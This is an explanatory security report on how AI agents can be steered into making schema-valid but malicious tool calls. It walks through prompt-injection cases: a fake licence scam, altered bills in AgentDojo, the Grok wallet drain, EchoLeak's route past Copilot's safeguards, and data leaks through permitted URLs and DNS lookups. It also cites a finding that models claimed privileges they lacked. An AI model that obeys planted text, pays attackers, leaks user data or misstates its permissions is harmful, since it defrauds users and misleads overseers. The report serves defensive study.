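# Schema-valid but malicious tool-call arguments

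## How a tool call is built, checked and influenced by outside text

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database, editing a file or sending a message. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and conventional software around the model executes the request. That software needs predictable input, so each tool comes with a schema that declares the arguments' types, required fields, permitted values and text patterns. A call is schema-valid when it meets every condition in the schema, whatever effect its values have.

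This gives attackers an opening, because an email address that an attacker supplies has the same form as one that the user supplies. The risk grows as agents gain tools that take actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant standard for connecting agents to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

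### From the user's request to the executed call

Take an agent with a tool `send_email(recipient, subject, body)` and a user who asks it to send Dana the minutes of the morning's meeting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions together with the user's request. It may fetch reference documents and reason through a plan. The model then writes a tool call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. For the minutes, the call might look like this:

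```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "dana@example.com",
    "subject": "Minutes of this morning's meeting",
    "body": "Hi Dana, the minutes are below."
  }
}
```

Before the tool runs, a validator (ordinary code, with no language model in it) compares the arguments with the schema. A reasonable schema for this tool would be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
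    "recipient": {
      "type": "string",
      "format": "email",
      "pattern": "^[^@]+@[^@]+$"
    },
    "subject": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 150 },
    "body": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "subject", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each kind of condition catches a particular kind of error. The table includes `enum`, a list of permitted values, which the schema above does not use.

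| Condition | What it rejects | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | A recipient given as a number or a list | Any string |
| `required` | A call with no recipient | A call with the wrong recipient |
| `additionalProperties: false` | An extra `bcc` field | The same outside address in `recipient` |
| `format` | "Dana", or a phone number | Any address with correct syntax |
| `pattern` | Text that does not match, such as an address outside one company's domain if the pattern ends in that domain | Every address that does match |
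| `enum` | Any value missing from the list | Any value on the list, whichever one the user meant |

`format` and `pattern` are weaker than they look. In the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the usual language for such declarations, `format` is an annotation by default, so a validator may ignore it unless the developer turns on enforcement. A `pattern` can match anywhere in the string unless the developer anchors it at both ends, as the caret and dollar sign do here. `enum` is the strongest of these constraints. On `recipient`, it would turn the schema into an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted values. That suits a tool that only writes to a few addresses but is too restrictive for a general email assistant.

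Schemas can also constrain how arguments combine. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, gives the example of a bank-transfer tool whose schema requires exactly one valid set of arguments, so a call cannot mix the account numbers of an internal transfer with the international bank codes of a wire. This guards against muddled calls, but a wire to a thief's account still fits the schema if its codes are valid.

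### Generating only valid calls

A developer can also prevent the model from producing an invalid call. Vendors call this "strict" or "structured" output, and the general name is constrained generation. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how it works. A model writes in tokens, which are short fragments of text, and normally any token can come next. In strict mode, OpenAI's software converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and lowers the probability of all the others to effectively zero. For instance, the grammar allows an opening brace at the start of a call but not halfway through a field name.

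On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a model from 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A newer model trained on schemas matched it 93% of the time, and adding the grammar raised that to 100%. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, tells developers that they need not worry about a missing required key or an invalid `enum` value. It lists two exceptions: the model may refuse the request, or the output may hit a length limit and stop early.

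In the email example, once the model has opened the `recipient` string, the grammar allows any characters that can form a string, including both Dana's address and a stranger's. The software built the grammar from the schema alone, before the user had asked for anything, so it could not favour either address. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the model can still make mistakes inside the values. The company was referring to honest errors, such as a wrong step in an equation, but an attacker's value gets through for the same reason.

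Models seldom depart from a tool's documented schema, even without an attacker or a strict mode. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models six tools with documented schemas and set them tasks that required powers the schemas did not offer. All but one of the tools also accepted risky parameters that the documentation left out. The models submitted one of these in 0.78% of cases. In 65.95% of cases, though, the accompanying text claimed or implied a privilege that nobody had granted, such as running code outside its sandbox. The larger figure needs care because a keyword filter and a second language model scored the text, and a model can claim to have left a sandbox without having done so. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a developer can learn very little about what a model is trying to do from its adherence to the schema.

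### How outside text reaches an argument

A wrong address can be an accident, but it is an attack if someone else arranged for it to be there. The agent's loop makes this possible. Wang and colleagues classify the text that enters a model's context by how much it should be trusted. The developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted, while tool results are not, because they come from an environment that the agent's operator does not fully control. Separators mark the boundaries between these parts, but the model processes them all as a single sequence, and text in an untrusted part can imitate text in a trusted one.

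Indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the text changes what the agent does. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the agent's prompt instead. Alam and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect kind in 2023. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 study indirect injection, and 30 study attacks that aim to corrupt what the system does, mostly by hijacking its goal or its actions.

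An agent can be hijacked while still carrying out the user's task. Suppose the user says that Dana's address is somewhere in last week's correspondence. The agent searches the mailbox, and one of the results is a message from an attacker that gives a different address as Dana's new one. The model copies that address into `recipient`, and the agent sends the email with the right subject and minutes to the wrong address. The planted text doesn't have to contain a command, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may miss it.

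The agent also cannot ignore what it reads in the mailbox, because the user told it to look there. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorized the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly specify the whole task in the prompt, which makes defences that discard outside text look better than they are. This criticism is fair, and it applies to every attack in which the poisoned source is also the one the agent is supposed to use.

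Long before language models, security engineers called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission gives the billing file's name, which is well formed, as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrites the file. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same failure, in which outside text gains the authority of the human user. For example, an attacker who cannot send mail from the user's account may be able to get the agent to send it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also lists the confused deputy, in a form specific to MCP servers that act as proxies.

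### Form, permission and intent

Software that stands between a model and a tool could ask three different questions about a call.

- **Form.** Is the call well formed? A validator answers this from the call and the schema, and needs nothing else.
- **Permission.** May this agent use this tool? The answer depends on who is calling, with which credentials, under which policy.
- **Intent.** Did the user authorize these values? Answering this takes the user's request, some idea of what the user left to the agent's judgment, and preferably provenance, the record of which source a value came from.

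The email to the false Dana passes on form and permission and fails only on intent, which most systems never check. Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction in access-control terms when they note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. They propose making this decision at each call, using records of who delegated what to whom and where the content behind the call originated. Their paper is a literature review with a proposed architecture, so it doesn't measure how well such a decision works in practice, but they name run-time enforcement as one of the main remaining gaps. This report uses the term "authorization of intent" for the missing decision, which is whether the user asked for or delegated this call with these values. A check on form cannot settle that, since an identical call can be right for one user and wrong for another.

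That ruling matters more for some arguments than for others. In the email, `recipient` is an authority-bearing argument because it determines who receives the message. File paths, web addresses, repository names and commands play the same role in other tools. `subject` and `body` are content arguments, which carry material to be sent or stored. An attacker who controls only the body can still do harm by putting false or embarrassing words in front of Dana. Control of the recipient lets the attacker receive whatever the user meant for Dana, and the attacker gets more of it when the agent fills in the rest of the email accurately.

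Whether a value is only content depends on what the receiving system does with it, not on its data type. The text of a file is content until some program runs it. A database tool may take its whole query as one string, which contains both the part that decides which records to read and the part that only formats them. The MCP specification gives such a tool, `execute_sql`, as an example, with `query` declared as a plain string.

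### What MCP asks of clients and servers

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 (ITmedia, *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. A client inside the agent's application asks the server for its tools, receives a name, description and input schema for each, and then calls a tool by sending its name and arguments. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

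Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires clients and servers to support JSON Schema 2020-12 and to validate each schema under the rules of the edition it uses. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says servers must validate all tool inputs, and gives a date in the wrong format and a value out of range as examples of input errors. Under the specification, clients should pass these errors back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. If an attacker plants an address that contains a typing error, the model may therefore correct it and retry the call.

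Servers must also implement access controls, which Model Context Protocol (2024) already required in its November 2024 version. Since July 2026, each web request has carried the tool's name in a header so that gateways can authorize calls directly from headers, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that reads only the tool's name can identify a `send_email` call but not its recipient. Servers may mark individual parameters to be copied into headers too, but Model Context Protocol advises against this for personal data, which seems to include most email addresses.

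The specification relies on a person to check that a call matches the user's intent. Clients *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and *should* show the arguments before sending the call, to guard against data theft. These are recommendations, and the protocol doesn't prescribe a particular interface. If a client follows them, the defence depends on the user noticing an unfamiliar address. The server can't check intent because each request must stand on its own, and the required fields (the protocol version, the client's capabilities, the tool's name and the arguments) don't include what the user originally asked for.

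The July 2026 version of MCP also introduced a new kind of argument that carries authority. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a handle, an identifying string that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone able to insert or read that string in the conversation can exploit it. The warning is too broad for servers that follow the guidance in Model Context Protocol and check on every call that the caller has rights over the handle. That check stops an outsider who has copied the string, but it doesn't stop planted text from steering the agent to the wrong one of the user's own baskets, because the user has rights over both. On a server without logins, a handle works for whoever holds it, and the guidance is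 only to make it hard to guess and have it expire after a while.

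## A payment or message sent to the attacker's address

An agent that can spend money is vulnerable to the same attack as in the email to the false Dana. A payment tool's schema requires an amount and either a payee or a checkout link, and a thief can supply valid values for all of these. Scammers have begun to plant such details on the open web for agents to find. The published cases range from a $3 licence fee to a cryptocurrency transfer worth $150,000 or more. Only the largest case has reports of an agent actually losing money.

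### The three-dollar licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents a website that posed as the manual for a fake Python library called `requests-secure-v2`. ThreatLabz, the security company's research team, published the findings around the start of July 2026.

The scammer filled the page's code with search terms so that it would rank high when programmers or their coding agents searched for help installing the library or fixing its errors. An agent that opened the page read that a certain error came from a missing licence key and that a $3.00 developer licence would resolve it. The scammer hid this claim from human visitors by putting it in a block of text positioned off the edge of the screen and in the page's JSON-LD, structured data that helps search engines interpret a site. The JSON-LD also gave a checkout link at Stripe, a legitimate payment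 company. For agents with a cryptocurrency wallet, the page carried code to send about 0.0012 ether to an address fixed in the script and then display a fake key. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary page text, though it expects this to vary between agents.

The resulting payment call looks normal. The link leads to a real payment company, the amount is a small positive number, and the description fits a programming job. Many honest vendors also sell software keys through checkout links in their documentation, so an agent authorized to make small purchases can't recognize the fraud just because the link came from a web page. People may not recognize it either. The page showed the same payment options to human visitors who opened it in a desktop browser, so the scammer evidently hoped to fool programmers as well as their agents.

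To test whether agents would pay, ThreatLabz built one with browsing and payment tools. It ran the agent in a sandbox with no real funds and set no spending limit, to measure the largest possible exposure. ThreatLabz gave the agent standing instructions to help developers with coding problems, work independently and decide for itself which tools to use. The team tested the agent with 26 models, and it paid when running on four of them: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

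The 15% is the share of models that paid, so it can't be read as the probability that an attack succeeds. Zscaler doesn't state how many times it ran each model, and a model that paid once might refuse on the next attempt. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since a real deployment might tell the agent to ask before buying anything. On the other hand, the test used one fixed page that its author had not tuned to any particular model. The test shows that some widely used models will buy a worthless licence for a user who only wanted help with code.

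It is unknown whether any agent outside the laboratory made such a payment. ThreatLabz found that the scammer's wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the page requested, so the team thinks the scammer may have used the same address in earlier attacks. The wallet also wouldn't show card payments made through Stripe, the page's other payment method. The only agent payments in Zscaler's report were made by its own test agent, which spent no real money. However, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, lists unauthorized payments and financial losses among the results.

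In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the scammer chose sums of 1 to 5 dollars to avoid fraud alerts and stay well within the spending limits users typically give their agents. This is plausible, but Zscaler's experiment can't support it because the test agent had no spending limit. Three dollars is also a believable price for a small licence, to humans as well as agents.

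There is some evidence against this from the same scammer. ThreatLabz traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a similar site, on subjects from restaurant bookings to visa applications. One of the sites sells running shoes and had already appeared in *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The site's hidden text urged agents to buy a pair immediately, at a listed price of $45. If the scammer did aim to stay under spending limits, those limits were not always a few dollars.

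Zscaler found a second campaign that targeted an earlier step, the agent's choice of which web address to trust. A site with a lookalike name imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text told models to treat it as the official one. ThreatLabz removed the payment tool, gave the agent page contents and asked which addresses it could trust for DeBank. When the pages included the genuine site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Neither model is among the four that paid for the licence. An agent that accepts the wrong site may use its address in later calls, or pass it to a user who then logs in there.

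### A bill that the user asked the agent to pay

In the licence scam the user never mentioned a payment, which gives a defender something to work with. The harder case is a user who asks for a payment and leaves the details to a document. AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, includes a banking task of this kind: the user tells the agent to pay a bill, and the account number is in the bill file. The agent opens the file, reads the amount and the account, and makes a call along these lines (the account numbers are invented):

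```json
{
  "name": "send_money",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "GB00EXMP00000000000001",
    "amount": 98.70,
    "subject": "December bill"
  }
}
```

Now suppose that an attacker can edit the file, or has managed to put a false bill in its place. The attacker changes one line, and the agent makes this call instead:

```json
{
  "name": "send_money",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "GB00EXMP00000000000002",
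    "amount": 98.70,
    "subject": "December bill"
  }
}
```

Both calls satisfy any reasonable schema for the tool. Real international account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors, but the attacker's account is real, so its check digits are correct. The agent has permission to send money in both cases. Provenance doesn't distinguish the calls either, because both account numbers came from the file the user named.

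A rule that the agent may pay only an account number the user typed would stop the theft, but it would also stop the honest payment, because the user typed no account number in either case. The user made the request to avoid copying the number out, and people who pay bills by hand also trust the number printed on the page. An account number the user didn't type is therefore not proof of an attack, but it needs support from another source. In this example, that source would have to be outside the file, such as the supplier's earlier bills or a list of registered payees.

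The user authorized paying whatever account the supplier had put on the bill. The second call falls outside that authorization only because the supplier did not write the account number, and no component that handles the call can directly observe who wrote it.

AgentDojo (2024) places an agent in simulated settings, including a bank account, a mailbox and a workplace chat, with tools to operate each. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's own account. The attacker's text appears in material the agent reads during the task, such as a bill. After each run, conventional code inspects the simulated environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and, separately, whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

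The benchmark reports three rates from these checks. Benign task success is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. The second rate is the share of user tasks that it completes under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Developers of defences have to report all three, because each is easy to improve alone. An agent that refuses every transfer has an attack success rate of zero on the banking tasks, but it also fails to pay any bills. An agent that accepts any account number in a file the user named will pay every bill, including those an attacker has altered.

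The scoring does not need a language model to judge whether an attack worked, since the money either reached the attacker's account or did not. AgentDojo's usual attacker adds an instruction for the agent to obey, whereas the attacker in the example above only replaces a number, so a defence trained to notice instructions might work against the first and fail against the second. AgentDojo's main weakness is that it is simulated. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, object that existing tests are often small, purely simulated or limited to a few channels. Their benchmark runs agents in a setting closer to real use and plants text in email, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats.

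### A public reply that moved money

In May 2026, Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, had a link to a cryptocurrency wallet through Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. An attacker posted a message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code with extra formatting as noise. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's public reply translated the code into plain English and included Bankrbot's handle. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that most of the funds came back.

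The details of the attack are less certain than the loss because somebody deleted the original post, and CryptoSlate had to rely on what other users wrote about it. Its review also indicates that the wallet's transfer privileges inside Bankrbot's system had expanded before the attack, which it connects with a claim about an NFT (a unique digital token). If so, the attacker needed wider permissions as well as a cleverly worded message.

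This case is useful because the malicious value was in a different kind of argument. In the email to Dana, the attacker's address was in `recipient`. Grok only wrote a public reply, so the malicious value was in the reply's text, which is a content argument. That text gained authority when Bankrbot read it and acted on it as an order.

Bankrbot was the confused deputy. It had permission to move the wallet's tokens, and it treated text that Grok had only translated for a stranger as a decision by whoever controlled the wallet. The person who wrote the order had no rights over the wallet. Grok could have refused to decode the message, but that would be a weak defense to rely on, since public chatbots normally translate text for strangers.

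### How common planted instructions are

The cases so far don't show how likely an agent is to meet such a page, but several teams have searched the web for planted instructions and found them rare, mostly crude and seldom about money.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the best count of prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they reviewed the matches and removed tutorials and news articles, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed four out of five of these injections on their own sites. Much of that text aims to spoil the output of programs that copy the site's content, or to forbid them to use it.

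To study the purpose of the planted text, they added examples from two search services for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. Only 13 of these were meant to extract secrets, and 157 were meant to make a model issue destructive commands. Payment fraud is not among their categories.

In April 2026, Google reported a scan of the same archive. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes one that asked the agent to email the machine's list of user accounts and its folder of login keys to the attacker's address.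 Google thought that page was an experiment by the site's author.

Google's main caveat is that few attacks were sophisticated. The researchers did not see significant use of the advanced techniques that security experts had published in 2025, and they concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. They also saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be small. Google also left out most social media, where the attack on Grok took place.

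Security companies have found payment instructions when searching their own data for malicious pages. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Forcepoint, 22 April 2026) describes ten texts planted on live sites, two of which concerned money. One contained button-by-button directions for an agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. The other used invented metadata tags to steer payments towards a Stripe donation link. Seven weeks earlier, Unit 42 had described four payment cases: the running shoes, the same $5,000 transfer, a forced donation, and the purchase of a paid subscription to an AI service.

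The companies interpret such pages differently. Sewani takes the exact amount and the click-by-click steps as signs that the author meant the attack for immediate use. Google's researchers, looking at other, similarly crude pages, mostly saw individuals experimenting. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Sewani thinks that templates shared between sites point to organized tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Unit 42 reports an agent that made a payment, and Unit 42 rated the severity of its cases by what the attacker wanted because it had little information on which attacks worked.

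The low counts are less reassuring than they look, for two reasons. First, the large scans started from stock phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, so they would tend to miss a page that presents a purchase as a routine step. Zscaler describes the licence scam as presenting the purchase this way and mentions no stock phrase in it. Second, agents don't read web pages at random. The licence scammer tried to get one page to the top of the results for a particular search, and the average over a billion pages is irrelevant to an agent that runs that search.

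### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to such text. They drew 100 distinct planted texts from their collection, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

| Group of models | Runs | Followed the planted text | Pointed out the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
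| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source, such as GPT models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, the models obeyed the hidden text in 3.9% of runs overall, and the small models did so in 8%. With the page's markup intact, the overall figure was 1.1%, probably because the markup reveals that the author had hidden the text. Part of this drop comes from how failed runs were counted. In about a fifth of the runs with markup, the page was too long for the model to produce a usable answer, and those runs count as ones in which the attack did not work.

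In six runs, the model identified the planted instruction as malicious but still followed it, for example by answering in German. A payment agent's warning in its final summary would be little use if the money had already been sent.

These rates are lower than Zscaler's 4 models out of 26, but Khodayari and colleagues counted runs, whereas Zscaler counted models. Khodayari and colleagues also used crude texts and models that could only write a summary, while Zscaler used a page designed to sell a licence and an agent that had both a payment tool and instructions to solve the problem independently. Zscaler's planted text also fit the task better, because a missing licence is a believable obstacle for an agent trying to make code run, while an order to recite random numbers has nothing to do with summarizing an article. A low rate on irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence of a low rate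 on believable text.

There is therefore no single figure for how often models comply, and a low rate for a summarizer is not evidence that an agent with a credit card is safe. The four models that paid are not the latest from their makers, and newer ones may do better on the same page, but attackers can also write better pages. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone. A payment system would be safer if its last line of defence did not depend on the model's judgement.

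### Signed payment mandates

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide something firmer. It rests on digital signatures, which allow anyone to verify who approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, explain the procedure and then attack it. A purchase under AP2 leaves behind three signed records, called mandates:

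- The Intent Mandate states what the user wants to buy.
- The Cart Mandate fixes the item, the price and the shipping details.
- The Payment Mandate authorizes the transfer of money to the merchant.

When the user is present, they review and approve each of these in turn. The merchant's side then verifies the signatures before any money moves, and may also ask for a one-time code.

AP2's mandates are an improvement on a bare `send_money` call. If planted text changes the payee or the price after the user has approved the cart, the signature no longer matches and the payment fails. The mandates also attach to the call a record of who agreed to what, which an ordinary schema has no place for.

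The signatures do not show how the item got into the cart. Debi and colleagues built a working AP2 shop in which four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled shopping, the merchant's catalogue, payment processing and the user's credentials. The request was always for a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use. In the attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the shopping agent to rank that product first.

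Without the attack, no irrelevant product ranked first in ten trials. With it, the merchant's product ranked first in all ten. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product matched enough of the request that the attack's influence was harder to prove. With so few trials, the results are still compatible with a true rate of around 70%. Even that would be far above the rates for summarizers, presumably because the agent's task is to rank products and the instruction changed that task only slightly.

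The same paper describes a second attack, in which a dishonest user typed the instructions directly and tried to obtain another customer's stored data. It succeeded in two of ten trials, and the system made a partial attempt in three more. In one typical failure, the system accepted a claimed identity, which was a well-formed value for the lookup, and fetched the matching records without checking again who was asking.

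Debi and colleagues conclude that AP2 protects the execution of a payment but leaves the decision behind it exposed. Their experiments support this for product ranking, but they did not measure payments to the wrong party. A user who follows the procedure still sees the shoes and the price before signing, and can reject them. The attack they demonstrate is closer to steering the user toward a particular product than to replacing the seller's account number with the attacker's.

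The review helps more when the user can see that something is wrong. Someone who wanted help running a free Python library would probably balk at a cart containing a 3-dollar licence, though the scammer hoped that some humans would pay. With the altered bill, the user would see the right amount and description, and an account number that few people could tell from the supplier's. A signature on that record would prove that the user had approved a payment to the thief.

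AP2 also supports delegated purchases, in which the user isn't there to approve the transaction in real time. Debi and colleagues tested only purchases with the user present. If nobody checks the cart, a merchant can in effect make the sale by pushing a product to the top of the ranking.

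## Data carried out through a permitted web address

The attackers in the previous section needed an agent that could pay or post. Many agents can do neither but have a tool that fetches web pages, which developers tend to treat as safe because it only reads. But to read a page, the agent must send a request, and whoever runs the server receives it. An attacker who can influence the requested address can use it to carry the user's data out.

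### What a fetch sends

Suppose the tool is `fetch_page(url)`, and its schema requires a string in the format of a web address. A call might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "fetch_page",
  "arguments": {
    "url": "https://notes.example/view/agenda?ref=Q3"
  }
}
```

Three parts of the address can carry data.

| Part | In the example | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | `notes.example` | The operator of the domain's name server, during the lookup that turns the name into a numeric address |
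| Path | `/view/agenda` | The operator of the web server |
| Query string | `ref=Q3` | The operator of the web server |

Encryption hides the path and query from eavesdroppers but not from the server that receives the request. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. The user may not notice a request made in the background, for example when an app loads an image.

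The `url` argument determines which server the agent contacts, but everything after the host name can also carry data. If a developer fixes the host with a `pattern` in the schema, the tool will still accept any path and query on that host. Fixing those as well would limit the tool to a set list of pages.

*Takedown* (2025), a security analysis of coding agents, describes one agent that fetched pages without user approval. By default, the agent's context included details of the system and the contents of any open files, so planted text could make it send these out immediately. The analysis also combined the fetch tool with the agent's ability to read other files, which exposed any file on the user's machine.

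One request can carry roughly 1,500 bytes in its address, or about 250 words of English. Most software accepts addresses of 2,000 characters. If each character is one of 64 that need no special treatment (upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two punctuation marks), it carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, for a total of 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits. A 60,000-byte report would need 40 requests. The 1,500-byte estimate is slightly high, since the host name uses some of the characters and the model would have to encode the data without mistakes. But the HTTP standard recommends that software accept at least 8,000 characters, which would allow four times as much.

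The host name holds less, at most 253 characters. Upper and lower case are equivalent, so an attacker would use an alphabet of 32 symbols at 5 bits each. With 200 characters available for data, one lookup carries 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for many passwords and access keys. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, demonstrates such a leak. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran several network diagnostic commands without asking the user, and planted text could make it look up a name that contained a key from a local file, without opening a web page.

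Leaking a few bytes can also expose much more data. In a post about a Microsoft agent, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OneDrive, Microsoft's file service, can create download links that need no further login. An attacker who receives one of these links can download the whole file, however large.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack.

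Copilot could not send messages, so the attackers needed another way to get data out. When the employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive item in the model's context into the address of an image. Copilot included the image in its answer, and the employee's browser tried to load it automatically. To make retrieval more likely, Aim Labs wrote one long email with sections on common office topics, such as staff leave.

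Microsoft had three safeguards in the way:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text. The email got past it because Aim Labs had worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. It missed a less common notation in which the address stands apart from the link.
- A content security policy, a list that the browser enforces, limited the hosts from which the page could load images.

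The list had about thirty entries, nearly all of them Microsoft services. Aim Labs first found a usable address under `*.sharepoint.com`, on a SharePoint site that the attacker would own. The site could fetch any outside address sent to it, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the site first. Another entry, `*.teams.microsoft.com`, covered a preview service at `asyncgw.teams.microsoft.com` that also fetched outside addresses and needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the service then requested the attacker's address with the data in it.

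Microsoft had permitted the address because Copilot's page shows images from Microsoft's own services. The policy governed where the browser could connect, but not where a Microsoft server connected next.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Aim Security told SC Media that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions two reported changes: Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Both changes make it harder for the attacker's text to work, but neither narrows the list of permitted image hosts.

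Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. That claim is too strong, because EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration and Rehberger had reported a similar no-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft addressed in May 2023 with a content security policy, the kind of safeguard EchoLeak bypassed two years later. Ravia makes a narrower claim that holds up better, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious material or put tight limits on what could leak.

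There was also no fetch call to check, because Copilot wrote an answer and the browser made the request. The same can happen in messaging apps, which often fetch a preview of any link in a message. The security company PromptArmor warns that an agent's reply can leak data this way before anyone clicks the link, and that the agent OpenClaw is exposed by default when used through Telegram. Guarding only the agent's own fetch tool would miss both routes. In 2026, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a flaw called SearchLeak again used an address that the model wrote and other software fetched.

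### The right company and the wrong account

In EchoLeak, a permitted host passed the data on. In October 2025, Rehberger showed that an attacker with an account on a permitted host can also collect the data directly from that host.

Anthropic had recently let its assistant, Claude, make network requests from the sandbox in which it runs code. The default setting allowed only a short list of hosts, mostly sources of software packages. The first host on the list was `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that this address also offers a Files API, which stores files for the account whose key is sent with the request.

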